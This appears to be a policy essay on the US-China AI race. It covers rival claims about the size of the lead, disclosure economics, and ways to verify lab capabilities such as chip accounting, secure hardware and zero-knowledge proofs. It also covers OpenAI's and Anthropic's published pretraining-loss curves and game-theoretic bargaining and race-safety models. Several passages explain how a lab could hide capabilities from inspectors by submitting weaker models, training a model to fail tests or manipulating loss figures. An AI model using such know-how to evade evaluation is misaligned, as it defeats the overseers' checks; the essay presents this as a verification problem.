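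Historians disagree about whether the exposure of Khrushchev's bluff about long-range missiles helped to cause the Cuban missile crisis. In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly placed shorter-range nuclear missiles in Cuba, within reach of much of the United States. On one account, Khrushchev wanted a quick substitute for the long-range force he had pretended to have. Khrushchev said he was protecting Cuba from an American invasion. The order of events fits the first account but doesn't prove it, and he may have had both reasons. If the exposure did contribute, it suggests that a laggard caught bluffing may try something more dangerous.

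### Public claims about the AI gap

People who make public claims about the AI race usually have something at stake too. A rival government has to take that into account, even though it doesn't make them wrong or dishonest. Soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Amodei discussed the American lead in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast. Anthropic gave its account in its May 2026 policy paper. In September 2026, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times covered American arguments about a slowdown in two articles, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) and *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). The table compares claims from these sources with the estimates of DeepSeek V4 Pro discussed earlier. The audiences and interests are inferences from what each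 speaker was arguing for.

| Date | Speaker | Claim | Likely audience | Likely interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Amodei, to ChinaTalk | One Chinese company has joined three to five American ones at or near the frontier | People who work on China policy | Tighter export controls |
| Spring 2026 | DeepSeek | Its new model is level with American models released two months earlier | Developers and customers | Wider use of its models |
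| Spring 2026 | CAISI, the US government's AI testers | The same model is about eight months behind | US officials and companies | Advancing American leadership in AI |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | The US is at least several months ahead and could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months | US policymakers | Tighter export controls and less copying of its models |
| Before May 2026 | Chinese AI executives, as reported by Anthropic | A shortage of chips could leave China further behind | Possibly Beijing or investors | Access to more chips |
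| 13 September 2026 | President Trump, as reported by Chen | The US is "leading China in AI" | American voters and companies | Avoiding limits on the industry |
| 15 September 2026 | House Speaker Mike Johnson, as reported by Qi | A moratorium would cost the US its edge over China | Congress and the public | Letting AI companies regulate themselves |
| 16 September 2026 | Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, in Qi | Chinese models are improving fast enough to make American companies nervous | Foreign readers of Chinese state media | Discrediting American pressure on China |

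Anthropic's paper is best read as advocacy. Its proposals would seem unnecessary if the current lead were very large, and pointless if it were already lost. The paper estimates a lead of "at least several months", which could become much longer if Washington acts soon. That is the kind of estimate that best supports the proposals, but it is also consistent with most independent measurements, so Anthropic's interest is not a reason to reject it.

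The paper is less even-handed about Chinese statements. Anthropic treats executives' complaints about chips as confirmation that export controls work, but suggests that Chinese officials who call the controls futile are probably trying to influence Washington. Both readings may be correct, but the executives also have interests. One of them dismissed the concern that buying American chips would slow China's efforts to make its own, an argument that seems aimed at Beijing.

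Chinese companies may not be able to escape export controls however they describe themselves. When DeepSeek did well in 2025, Amodei argued that its releases made the controls even more important. A year later, Anthropic cited Chinese companies' difficulties as evidence that the controls were working and should be tighter. Someone who already favours a policy can find support for it in a rival's strength or weakness, so the rival gains little by admitting either.

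Anthropic's and Amodei's claims about the value of a lead may matter more to a possible handoff than their estimates of the lead's size. Anthropic describes a lead as necessary for getting favourable terms from authoritarian states. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suggests that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. A Chinese official who believed this would expect worse terms every year and might want a deal quickly, or might first look for ways to disrupt the American lead. An official who doubted it could dismiss the comparison as an attempt to make China settle for less.

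In September 2026, commentators quoted in the state newspaper Global Times met American calls for a slowdown with that kind of suspicion. Ma said that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the safety argument a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming advantage. Neither was speaking as a negotiator. The Foreign Ministry responded more generally, warning against confrontation and calling for AI development open to all.

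The commentators had some evidence for their reading. Amodei's call for a slowdown came with demands for stricter chip controls and a crackdown on copying. He had connected the two in the ChinaTalk interview, saying that if the United States was two years ahead, it could use perhaps six months of that lead to work on safety and still stay in front. Such a slowdown would give a laggard no chance to catch up. But someone sincerely worried about safety might propose the same thing if they distrusted the Chinese government, as Amodei does.

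Global Times also reported that the performance gap had shrunk to 2.7 per cent, which would leave little of a lead to lock in. The two claims are compatible if the commentators expected China to overtake the United States soon, because a freeze would prevent that. An American who thought the gap was growing would see the same freeze as a sacrifice by the United States. So if the two sides disagree about the lead, one can offer a proposal it considers generous and the other can see it as hostile.

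A company can call for everyone to slow down without giving anything up, whether it fears an AI disaster or its competitors. Slowing down first, where rivals could see it, would be better evidence of its motives, because the company would be trading its lead for some safety. A company that mainly feared a disaster would have more reason to make that trade than one that mainly wanted to protect its lead.

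## What makes a capability disclosure believable

A lab that wants rivals to believe its claims can show what its models do, let inspectors in or publish internal records. According to a well-known argument from economics, if labs lost nothing by producing such evidence, their secrets would not last long.

### Why silence can give a leader away

Two 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, independently consider a seller who knows how good a product is and can stay silent about it but can't lie, because buyers can check every statement. Both conclude that the buyers would end up knowing the truth.

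The same reasoning applies to a leader in AI. Suppose the laggard thinks the leader's chance of winning a race is equally likely to be 60, 70, 80 or 90 per cent. Each side would lose 10 points by racing, as before. The laggard will agree to give the leader a share equal to its average estimate of the leader's chance, which is the midpoint of the acceptable range.

If no leader proves its chance, the laggard's estimate is 75 per cent, so a leader with a 90 per cent chance gains by proving it. Once all such leaders do, a silent leader must be one of the other three types, and the laggard's estimate for it falls to 70. A leader with an 80 per cent chance then gains by proving it too. Once those leaders do, the estimate falls to 65, and a leader with a 70 per cent chance also gains. Only the weakest leader has nothing to gain from proof, so the laggard can infer that a silent leader is the weakest.

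What economists call unravelling requires only that the laggard assume a leader is as weak as possible if it could have proved its strength but didn't. The laggard doesn't have to catch the leader lying.

### Why leaders keep quiet anyway

Labs do keep secrets, so some of the argument's assumptions must fail for them. The most obvious is that a leader loses nothing by proving its strength. In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia worked out what happens when disclosure harms the discloser. Suppose the leader loses 6 points by proving its strength, because the rival learns something useful from the evidence. Leaders with a 90 or 80 per cent chance still disclose. But a leader with a 70 per cent chance would be left with 64, and it gets 65 by staying silent, because the laggard can't tell it from the weakest kind. If disclosure loses the leader 12 points, no leader discloses. Even the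 strongest would be left with 78, and it can expect 80 from racing.

Rivals may also be unsure whether any proof exists. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) considers investors who can't tell whether a company's managers are hiding bad news or have no news. Suppose only half of AI leaders, strong and weak alike, have evidence they could show. Those with evidence of an 80 or 90 per cent chance of winning show it. The silent group then contains every leader without evidence, plus the weaker ones hiding theirs, and its average chance of winning is about 72 per cent. A leader with a 70 per cent chance now gains by staying silent. A leader with a 90 per cent chance but no evidence races, because the laggard will concede only as much as a 72 per cent chance warrants.

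A lab could sincerely claim to lack proof, at least about how fast its lead compounds. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure about it. If the people with the best access are this unsure what the evidence means, a rival can't treat a lab's silence as an admission.

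Finally, the leader may gain nothing from being believed. The strong leader has a 90 per cent chance of winning and a fallback of 80. If the laggard makes the final offer and knows the leader is strong, it offers exactly 80. If the laggard doesn't know, it may offer 80 anyway, or it may offer 50, in which case the leader refuses and races, with an expected payoff of 80. The leader ends up with 80 in every case, so even a small drawback to disclosure is enough to keep it quiet. A weak leader also stays quiet, because revealing its weakness would end any chance of being offered 80 by mistake. Since both types stay quiet, the laggard learns nothing from silence.

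In this version, only the laggard benefits when a leader proves its strength. The laggard would keep 20 points in a deal with a strong leader and expects to get nothing from racing one. It could promise 85 points to any leader that proves its strength, but after seeing the proof, it would prefer to offer 80.

A strong leader gains from proving its strength if it makes the final offer. A laggard that thinks the leader is equally likely to be strong or weak will concede up to 85 points, while one that knows the leader is strong will concede up to 100, so proof gains a strong leader 15 points. Once strong leaders provide proof, the laggard takes silence as a sign of weakness and concedes no more than 70. Real negotiations probably fall between this case and one in which the laggard makes the final offer, so a leader's willingness to open its labs may depend on how much bargaining power it expects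 to have afterwards.

### A floor is easier to prove than a ceiling

An AI lab can prove that it has a capability more easily than it can prove that it lacks one. Similarly, someone can prove that they can lift 100 kilograms by lifting them, but failing to lift 110 proves little because they may not have tried. A lab whose model solves a very hard problem has shown that it is at least that capable. To show that it is no more capable, it would have to show that it has no better model, no undeclared chips and no way to get more out of the model it presented. A low score is weak evidence of a lab's limits, since the lab can submit last year's model or train a model to fail.

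Unravelling therefore works much better for parties that want to look strong. A leader that fears sabotage, or a rule against models above some level of ability, wants to look weak, so it must prove that it has no stronger model. Showing a modest model doesn't prove this, because a leader with a far better one in reserve could show the same thing. The laggard may wrongly suspect a leader that has only the modest model of hiding a better one, and that leader has no simple way to prove otherwise.

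The size of a lead also depends on what both sides have. In the earlier example, the leader put its lead at seven months and the laggard put it at three, because each had to guess how good the other's unreleased model was. If each showed the other its best model, and each believed it had seen the other's best, both would arrive at the true figure of six. A laggard that wants votes and computing power has good reason to show its best model, so the leader can probably trust the demonstration. The laggard has less reason to trust the leader's demonstration, because the leader might be holding back its best model to avoid alarming the laggard.

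### Ways to show a capability

The simplest way to make a disclosure believable is to demonstrate the capability publicly. Mathematics suits this well because outsiders can check a proof without learning how the model found it. But they can't see how many attempts the model needed, what those attempts cost or how much people helped. A laggard could get better evidence by choosing the problems itself and setting a deadline, so that the leader couldn't show one success and hide many failures.

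Demonstrations are less useful for the abilities that matter most in a conflict. A leader could prove that it can break into a rival's data centres by doing so, but the rival would then fix the weakness and might retaliate. The leader could instead attack a copy of the rival's systems, which would be less provocative but still help the rival find the weakness.

A lab can reveal much more if only a few people see it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would monitor how much of the lab's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Such evaluators can report on unreleased models and the speed of research, which a rival cannot measure from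 outside. They can also look for signs that the lab has more advanced capabilities than it has declared, so their reports can provide evidence about the upper limit of what it can do as well as the minimum.

A rival still has to trust the evaluators, as the October assessment of Anthropic shows. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was confidential and could help competitors move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

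This arrangement lets a reader see where the gaps are, but not what was left out. It may be good enough for an American company that knows METR's work. A Chinese lab would have to decide whether to trust an American organisation's conclusions about an American lab without seeing the main evidence. Using evaluators from both countries would solve that problem, but the leader would then have to show a rival's nominees the methods that give it its lead.

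Declarations of computing power come closest to setting an upper limit on the capability a lab could be hiding. If inspectors know where all of a lab's chips are and what they have been doing, the lab can't conduct a large training run in secret. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how such accounting might work. Inspectors would count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to make sure none were removed. The owner would keep a register of what the chips did, and inspectors could check it by rerunning some of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak anything.

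The owner would then have to show that the unverified chip time was too little for a violation. Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips running for 30 days, or 72 million chip-hours, and a forbidden training run would take 18 million. To rule it out, the inspectors have to confirm how more than 54 million chip-hours, three-quarters of the total, were used. If better methods halve the computing the run needs, they have to confirm more than 63 million, or seven-eighths. Any smuggled chips would add hours that aren't in the register.

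Scher and Thiergart consider it more reliable to track chips from the factory than to search for hidden data centres, partly because many small sites can train one model together. New chips could also report their own location by timing their exchanges with servers around the world, but an owner who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location. Even a perfect register of chips covers only what goes into a model, so it won't show whether a lab has found a much better training method and can get more from the same chips. A rival could also learn from the register how large the lab's data centres are and what the lab is working on, which would help anyone planning to sabotage the data centres.

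Tests on secure hardware would reveal less. Some chips can create a sealed environment that runs only code both sides have approved and keeps each side from reading the other's data. Outside testers could then question a model without showing the lab their questions or seeing the model's weights. DeepSeek could have objected to the American tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring of 2026 because it couldn't inspect the private ones. Secure hardware might have answered that objection if both sides had agreed on the code beforehand.

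The testers would also have to know that they had the right model. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking that the code and weights in the test match those the lab trains or deploys. A computer can do this by comparing digital fingerprints, short strings of characters that change if anyone alters a single weight. This stops a lab from swapping in a weaker model for the test, but it doesn't reveal a stronger one that the lab has never deployed. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could withstand tampering by a well-funded state, and said the science of testing models was still in its early stages.

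Cryptography offers a way to avoid relying on tamper-proof chips. The lab first publishes a fingerprint of its model, which commits it to one set of weights. The tester chooses the questions only after that, so the lab can't train the model on them. The lab then runs the model and gives the tester the answers, along with a zero-knowledge proof. This mathematical proof convinces the tester that the committed weights produced those answers to those questions, but reveals nothing about the weights beyond what the answers show. The tester can then work out the score.

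Producing such a zero-knowledge proof takes far more computation than running the model, which is a serious obstacle with the largest models. The proof also establishes only a minimum for the lab's capabilities, because the lab could commit to a mediocre model instead of its best one and the proof would still be valid.

### OpenAI publishes its training record

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November 2026, disclosed OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which the company's rivals could not have measured. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted AI developers to adopt loss as a shared measure of progress and to base safety standards on it. He acknowledged that the figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but considered shared safety measures more urgent.

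Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model. The model reads a vast amount of text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. To measure how well it has learned, researchers give it text that they kept out of the training data and record the probability, p, that it assigned to each token that in fact came next. For N tokens:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

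Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and lower is better. If a model gave every correct token a probability of one in four, its loss would be 1.39 and its perplexity would be 4, the same as for someone guessing among four equally likely options.

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 of the models it had trained since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample from its own codebase. Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines and found a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, roughly seven times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2 per cent a year before the break and about 14 per cent a year after it. The fit left out an unreleased internal model that was included in OpenAI's chart.

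The figures also show that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses even though nearly three years separated them, as Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out. Except for the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time must have come from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. GPT-6.2 was then a huge improvement on GPT-5.2, and the internal model was better still.

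People who studied the chart soon disagreed about what caused the break. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that public information explained most of it. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, had said that Spud, a model from around March 2026, was two years of research arriving at once. gw's explanation was that OpenAI fixed its problems, then applied the ideas that had built up in the meantime, using computing power that was already available. gw didn't claim to be certain, but thought any other explanation should have to be more convincing than this one.

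The break might also come partly from how OpenAI measured loss. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the figures correct for this. That change can't explain a break in 2026, because GPT-4o came out in 2024, but a change of this kind can alter the loss per token even if a model's predictions are equally good. Suppose a model's total loss over a 1,000-character text is 500. If the text splits into 250 tokens, the loss is 2 per token. If it splits into 200 longer tokens, the loss is 2.5 per token. The loss per character is 0.5 in both cases.

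Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact, partly because OpenAI had used only code, which recent models concentrate on more than older ones did. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured loss on code, web pages and other text for 19 open-weight models and found that the choice of text made little difference. This weakens Ord's objection, but closed models may behave differently.

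METR researchers added another possibility on 5 December. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that they were trying to explain why OpenAI's loss broke its trend when two broad capability indices didn't. They hypothesize that models differ in how well they use the many output tokens they produce when working through a problem at length. METR described the note as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual reports.

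### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, described this as responding in kind and said that labs rarely share such data. Unravelling would look similar, with one lab disclosing and its rivals following so as not to look weak. Don't Worry About the Vase had publicly called on Anthropic and Google to publish their figures. But Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, presented the disclosure as a contribution to a shared effort, and it came with several objections to basing a limit on loss.

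A reader can't tell who is ahead by putting the two curves on one chart. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes are comparable. A lab with very repetitive code would have a lower loss than a lab with varied code, even if their models were equally good.

Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces what works. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on AECI, the capability index Anthropic used. The differences between OpenAI's models were larger.

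| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score (AECI) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on AECI, though their losses are almost the same. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. If AECI rises about as fast as Epoch AI's index, 22 points is well over a year of progress. GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower than o3 despite having a clearly lower loss, so a rival that ranked the two by loss would have wrongly put GPT-4.5 ahead.

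Ivanov's results suggest how much progress, on average, doesn't show up in a model's loss. At a fixed loss, open-weight reasoning models gained 6.9 points a year on Epoch AI's index, 52 per cent of the 13.3 points a year gained at the open-weight frontier. The uncertainty range for that share is wide, at 35 to 75 per cent, and Ivanov doesn't know whether the result carries over to closed models. If it does, a rival that took a flat loss curve as a sign of no progress would miss about half of each year's progress.

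The third objection is that a lab can change the number. oaoage mentions doing this through the design of the training and the format of the test. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns every Z in the test text a probability of zero, which makes its perplexity infinite, but it could be as capable as any other model. As with other ceilings, a lab subject to a limit on loss would want to look worse than it is, and could easily do so. Kaplan also warns that such a limit would push labs towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

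### What a rival could infer

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat its measurements, because the sample comes from private code and the company doesn't release its raw pretrained models. Strictly speaking, the chart is an unproven claim. The drawback Pachocki mentions, that competitors get a clearer picture of the lab, doesn't prove it either. Only true figures give competitors that picture, so a lab that invented its figures would avoid the drawback.

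The best reason to believe the curve is its flat part, which shows three years of little progress in pretraining. A company that only wanted to impress its rivals would hardly have included those years, and they match what outsiders already believed about OpenAI's difficulties. The steep part deserves more caution because it supports the case for the shared limits Pachocki was proposing. But inventing it would have required many employees to keep quiet, and Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for checking a lab's claims.

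A rival that accepts the figures learns that OpenAI's base models improved quickly in 2026, and that the company had at least one model with a lower loss than anything it had released. Kaplan notes that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, so this is a useful hint about OpenAI's next products. The figures give only a minimum for OpenAI's capabilities, because the company could have left other models off the chart, and a low loss doesn't show what reinforcement learning has added or will add.

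The rival still can't tell from the two curves whether OpenAI or Anthropic is ahead, let alone by how many months. The labs could partly fix this by testing all their models on the same private text and reporting loss per character. Ivanov made a similar comparison of open models, using a measure that doesn't depend on how each model splits text. The labs could run the test on secure hardware so that none of them saw the text in advance. This would make the loss levels comparable, though each lab would still choose which model to submit.

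More data of this kind wouldn't show why loss began to fall faster, which matters more for estimating how decisive a lead could become. A rival that agrees with gw would expect OpenAI's progress to slow once it has caught up. A rival that thinks AI is already speeding up the research would expect the lead to compound. It might point out that, according to Lorica, Pachocki expects a burst of new training methods as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. Evidence from inside a lab about how much of its research AI does would help decide between these views, but Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence on that subject.

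## What disclosure does to the range of acceptable deals

The leader and the laggard may be no closer to a deal even after exchanging evidence that both believe. Shared evidence can reopen the range of acceptable deals, but it can also narrow the range, move it towards one end or eliminate it. The effect depends on what each side believed beforehand and what it learns. The table gives an example of each effect. Each side loses 10 points by racing, as before, except where the table gives another figure.

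| Effect | Estimates of the leader's chance before | Leader's share in an acceptable deal before | What changes | Leader's share in an acceptable deal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reopens the range | Leader 90%, laggard 60% | None | Both now say 75% | 65 to 85 |
| Narrows the range | Leader 65%, laggard 85% | 55 to 95 | Both now say 75% | 65 to 85 |
| Moves the range | Both 75% | 65 to 85 | Both now say 95% | 85 to 100 |
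| Empties the range | Both 75%, but the laggard doubts the leader's promises | 65 to 70 | Racing would cost the leader only 2 points | None |

### When the sides have misjudged each other

If the sides start with estimates of 90 and 60, evidence only has to narrow the gap to 20 points, which is their combined loss from racing.

Evidence from one side may be enough to make a deal possible. Suppose the true figure is 75. If only the leader discloses, the laggard's estimate might rise to 75 while the leader's stays at 90, and they could agree on a share for the leader between 80 and 85. If only the laggard discloses, the leader's estimate might fall to 75 while the laggard's stays at 60, and they could agree on a share between 65 and 70. The terms favour whichever side provided the evidence, so a laggard with a good unreleased model has a strong reason to show it rather than leave disclosure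 to the leader.

Disclosure narrows the range of acceptable deals when each side has been overrating the other. A leader that suspects its rival of hiding an excellent model might put its own chance of winning at only 65 per cent, while a laggard that believes the leader's boasts puts it at 85. Both would then accept any deal that gives the leader a share from 55 to 95 per cent. Once they learn that the true figure is 75, the range shrinks by half, to between 65 and 85. Many deals remain, but they may not be politically feasible. If the only workable arrangements gave the leader 60 or 90 per cent, both sides would have accepted either one before the disclosure, but afterwards one side would reject each.

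This is also a problem for deals that start inspections after signing. Suppose the two sides agree to give the leader a share of 60 while they still overrate each other. The leader then learns from the inspections that it could expect 65 from racing, and it wants to leave. Both sides would have kept to a deal that gave the leader between 65 and 85, but neither knew that when they signed.

### When the truth is bad for one side

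If both sides learn that the leader's chance is 95 per cent, the laggard can expect to lose 5 points by racing (a 5 per cent chance of winning 100, minus the cost of 10), so it would rather concede everything. The midpoint of the new range gives it 7.5 points, down from 25. A deal is still possible in principle, but a government might not survive signing it, and sabotage might look better than either signing or racing. Delaney thinks that more common knowledge about frontier AI would probably make war less likely, but warns that it could backfire if a country learns something alarming about its adversary.

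A cautious laggard may therefore prefer not to find out how decisive the lead is. Suppose both sides think the leader's chance of winning is equally likely to be 55 or 95 per cent, and they always settle on the midpoint of the range. If they sign now, the laggard gets 25. If they investigate first, it gets either 45 or 7.5. Investigating gives it slightly more on average, but a state that needs at least 20 to feel secure would rather sign now. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described this drawback of information in 1971, which arises because people can insure one another against a loss only while nobody knows who will suffer it.

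Evidence that both sides accept can rule out every deal if the laggard doubts the leader's promises. If the laggard can rely on them, agreed odds leave room for a deal as long as racing involves losses for the two sides. Suppose they are dividing 100 points, each expects to lose 10 by racing, and both put the leader's chance of winning at 75 per cent. The leader expects 65 from racing and intends to keep its word, so it wants at least 65 from a deal. The laggard expects 15 from racing, but it sees only an even chance that the leader will keep its promises, and expects nothing if the leader breaks them. It therefore wants a promise of at least 30, which leaves the leader at most 70. Tests then show that the leader's safety work is going unusually well and that it would lose only 2 points by racing. The leader now wants at least 73, so no deal is left. If the laggard could rely on the leader's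 promises, it would accept 15, and any share for the leader from 73 to 85 would still suit both.

News that the leader is weaker than both sides thought could have the same effect. Suppose each side still loses 10 points by racing, but both learn that the leader's chance is only 65 per cent. The leader now wants 55. The laggard expects 25 from racing, so it wants a promise of at least 50 and will concede no more than 50.

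### How knowledge changes the danger of the race

In these examples, disclosure doesn't affect how carefully the two sides build their AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues examine a race in which it does. Each of two states has a research capability, drawn at random, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Choosing more safety slows a state down. The winner then uses the technology, and its safety level is the probability that both states avoid a disaster. The researchers compare three conditions: neither state knows any capability, even its own; each knows only its own; or both know both.

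Knowing a rival's capability can make a state more or less careful. States that learn they are close cut corners to win, while those that learn they are far apart compete less, because the laggard has little to gain by cutting corners and the leader can be careful and still stay ahead. When capabilities are secret, most of the danger comes from weak states, which suspect they are behind and take risks to make up for it.

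The safer condition depends on m, the measure of decisiveness in the contest formula. In the main simulation, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. When m is 6, a lead of 0.5 in performance gives a 95 per cent chance of winning. No real lab is completely ignorant of its own strength, but such ignorance is always at least as safe as private knowledge, because a state that can't tell whether it is strong or weak has less reason to gamble.

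The calculation is simplest when the better performer always wins. The leader's safety level is then the capability gap divided by enmity (how much a side loses when its rival wins), up to 1. With an enmity of 0.9, a gap of 0.45 leads to disaster 50% of the time, and a gap of 0.09 leads to disaster 90% of the time. If the gap is 0.9 or more, the leader takes no risks.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had earlier studied this case, in which luck plays no part, in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). They concluded that the danger rises as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities, but their formulas give more mixed results. The table applies the formulas to two teams. The spread is the highest capability a team can have, and a larger spread makes capability matter more and cutting corners matter less.

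| Enmity | Spread of capability | Risk of disaster if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

With moderate enmity and a small spread, openness between the teams cuts the risk from 56 to 42 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this exception in the body of their paper. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the race and find that openness helps in many more cases.

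Neither model includes bargaining, and in both the researchers decide what the teams know. The results still matter for a handoff because the danger of the race affects each side's fallback, meaning what it can expect without a deal. Suppose both sides put the leader's chance of winning at 75 per cent, think a race has a 20 per cent chance of ending in a disaster that leaves nothing for either, and expect to lose 10 points each by racing. The leader's fallback is then 50 and the laggard's is 10, so any deal that gives the leader a share from 50 to 90 suits both. If disclosure showed that they were nearly level in capability and doubled the risk of disaster to 40 per cent, the range would widen to 35 to 95, provided both still put the leader's chance at 75 per cent.

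Disclosure that makes a race more dangerous can also make a deal easier to reach, provided both sides recognise the danger. It lowers the overall risk only if the talks then succeed often enough to offset the more dangerous race. Suppose that without disclosure the talks fail half the time and a race has a 20 per cent risk of disaster, so the overall risk is 10 per cent. If disclosure raises the risk from a race to 40 per cent, the talks would have to fail less than a quarter of the time for the overall risk to fall.

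Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as a technology matures, so they favour openness early and consider it more dangerous near the end. This is hard to apply to AI because the two sides may disagree about how decisive the race is, whereas in the model both know m. The researchers suggest that a state might cut corners just because it believes its rival considers the race decisive, but they leave this for future work.

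Their historical examples fit the model but are a weak test of it. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite four months later. South Africa secretly built its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990, which did not set off a race. But neither superpower needed to race South Africa, so secrecy may have had little to do with the absence of a race.

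### How fast the news travels

A laggard's position depends partly on whether it sees the leader's progress every week or once a year. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh found that a delay between building a model and releasing it makes a joint slowdown harder to sustain. In their analysis, two companies cooperate by developing AI no faster than safety research advances. If that pace is half their maximum, and new models stay hidden for six months, a company that cheats gains the equivalent of three months of full-speed development before its rival notices.

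Shortening the delay before companies reveal their models helps only when the danger is moderate. If the risk of disaster is low compared with the profits from racing, the companies race even if each reveals its models almost immediately. If the risk is high enough, they can keep to the slower pace however long the delay. In between, they can cooperate only if the delay is short enough, and Fudenberg and Koh see evaluators inside the labs as a way to achieve that. Even then, cooperation isn't certain, because a company that expects its rival to race may still do best by racing too.

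*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies companies that can stop for good but learn of each other's stops only after a random delay. Each would stop if it knew the other would, but fears that the other is the kind that never stops. They could both stop on an agreed date, or one could stop first and hope that the other follows.

Faster news makes it safer to stop first, because a willing rival follows sooner. But it also gives each company a reason to break an agreement to stop together. A company can keep racing past the agreed date and stop only after confirming that its rival has stopped. It loses little by waiting when news is fast, but if both companies wait, neither stops.

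In one example, a race leads to disaster after an average of one year (if the model's unit of time is a year), and each company thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news takes more than 28 months on average to arrive, the companies can still stop together on an agreed date. If it takes between seven and 28 months, they always race until disaster strikes. If it takes less than seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. A modest improvement in monitoring can therefore cause a race to disaster that a larger improvement would prevent.

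This trap requires very deep distrust. With the same numbers, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas produce it only when each company thinks there is about a 7 to 12 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop. At higher chances, faster news never rules out stopping, and below about 5 per cent, no speed of monitoring makes stopping first worthwhile.

### How people react to a rival they can see

Real decision makers may not calculate like this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) watched people play a simple race in pairs. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player ahead at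 the end won a large prize. However, the winner's risk of losing everything rose with how often they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

The results supported neither of the researchers' preregistered predictions. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent barely changed how often people chose Unsafe (0.03 standard deviations), and a player's general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. Players who faced a maximum risk of 10 per cent chose Unsafe more often than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation.

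The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. The odds were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model.

The effect in the paper's title is much weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe move, the pattern disappeared or reversed.

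Players could always see their rival's progress and choices, so the experiment doesn't compare openness with secrecy. But it suggests that evidence that a rival is cutting corners may provoke more corner-cutting than evidence that it is ahead. If so, a lab that proves its capabilities would do well to show its safety precautions too. This is tentative, because each choice depended on everything both players had done before, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating the links as cause and effect.

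### What inspectors learn besides the answer

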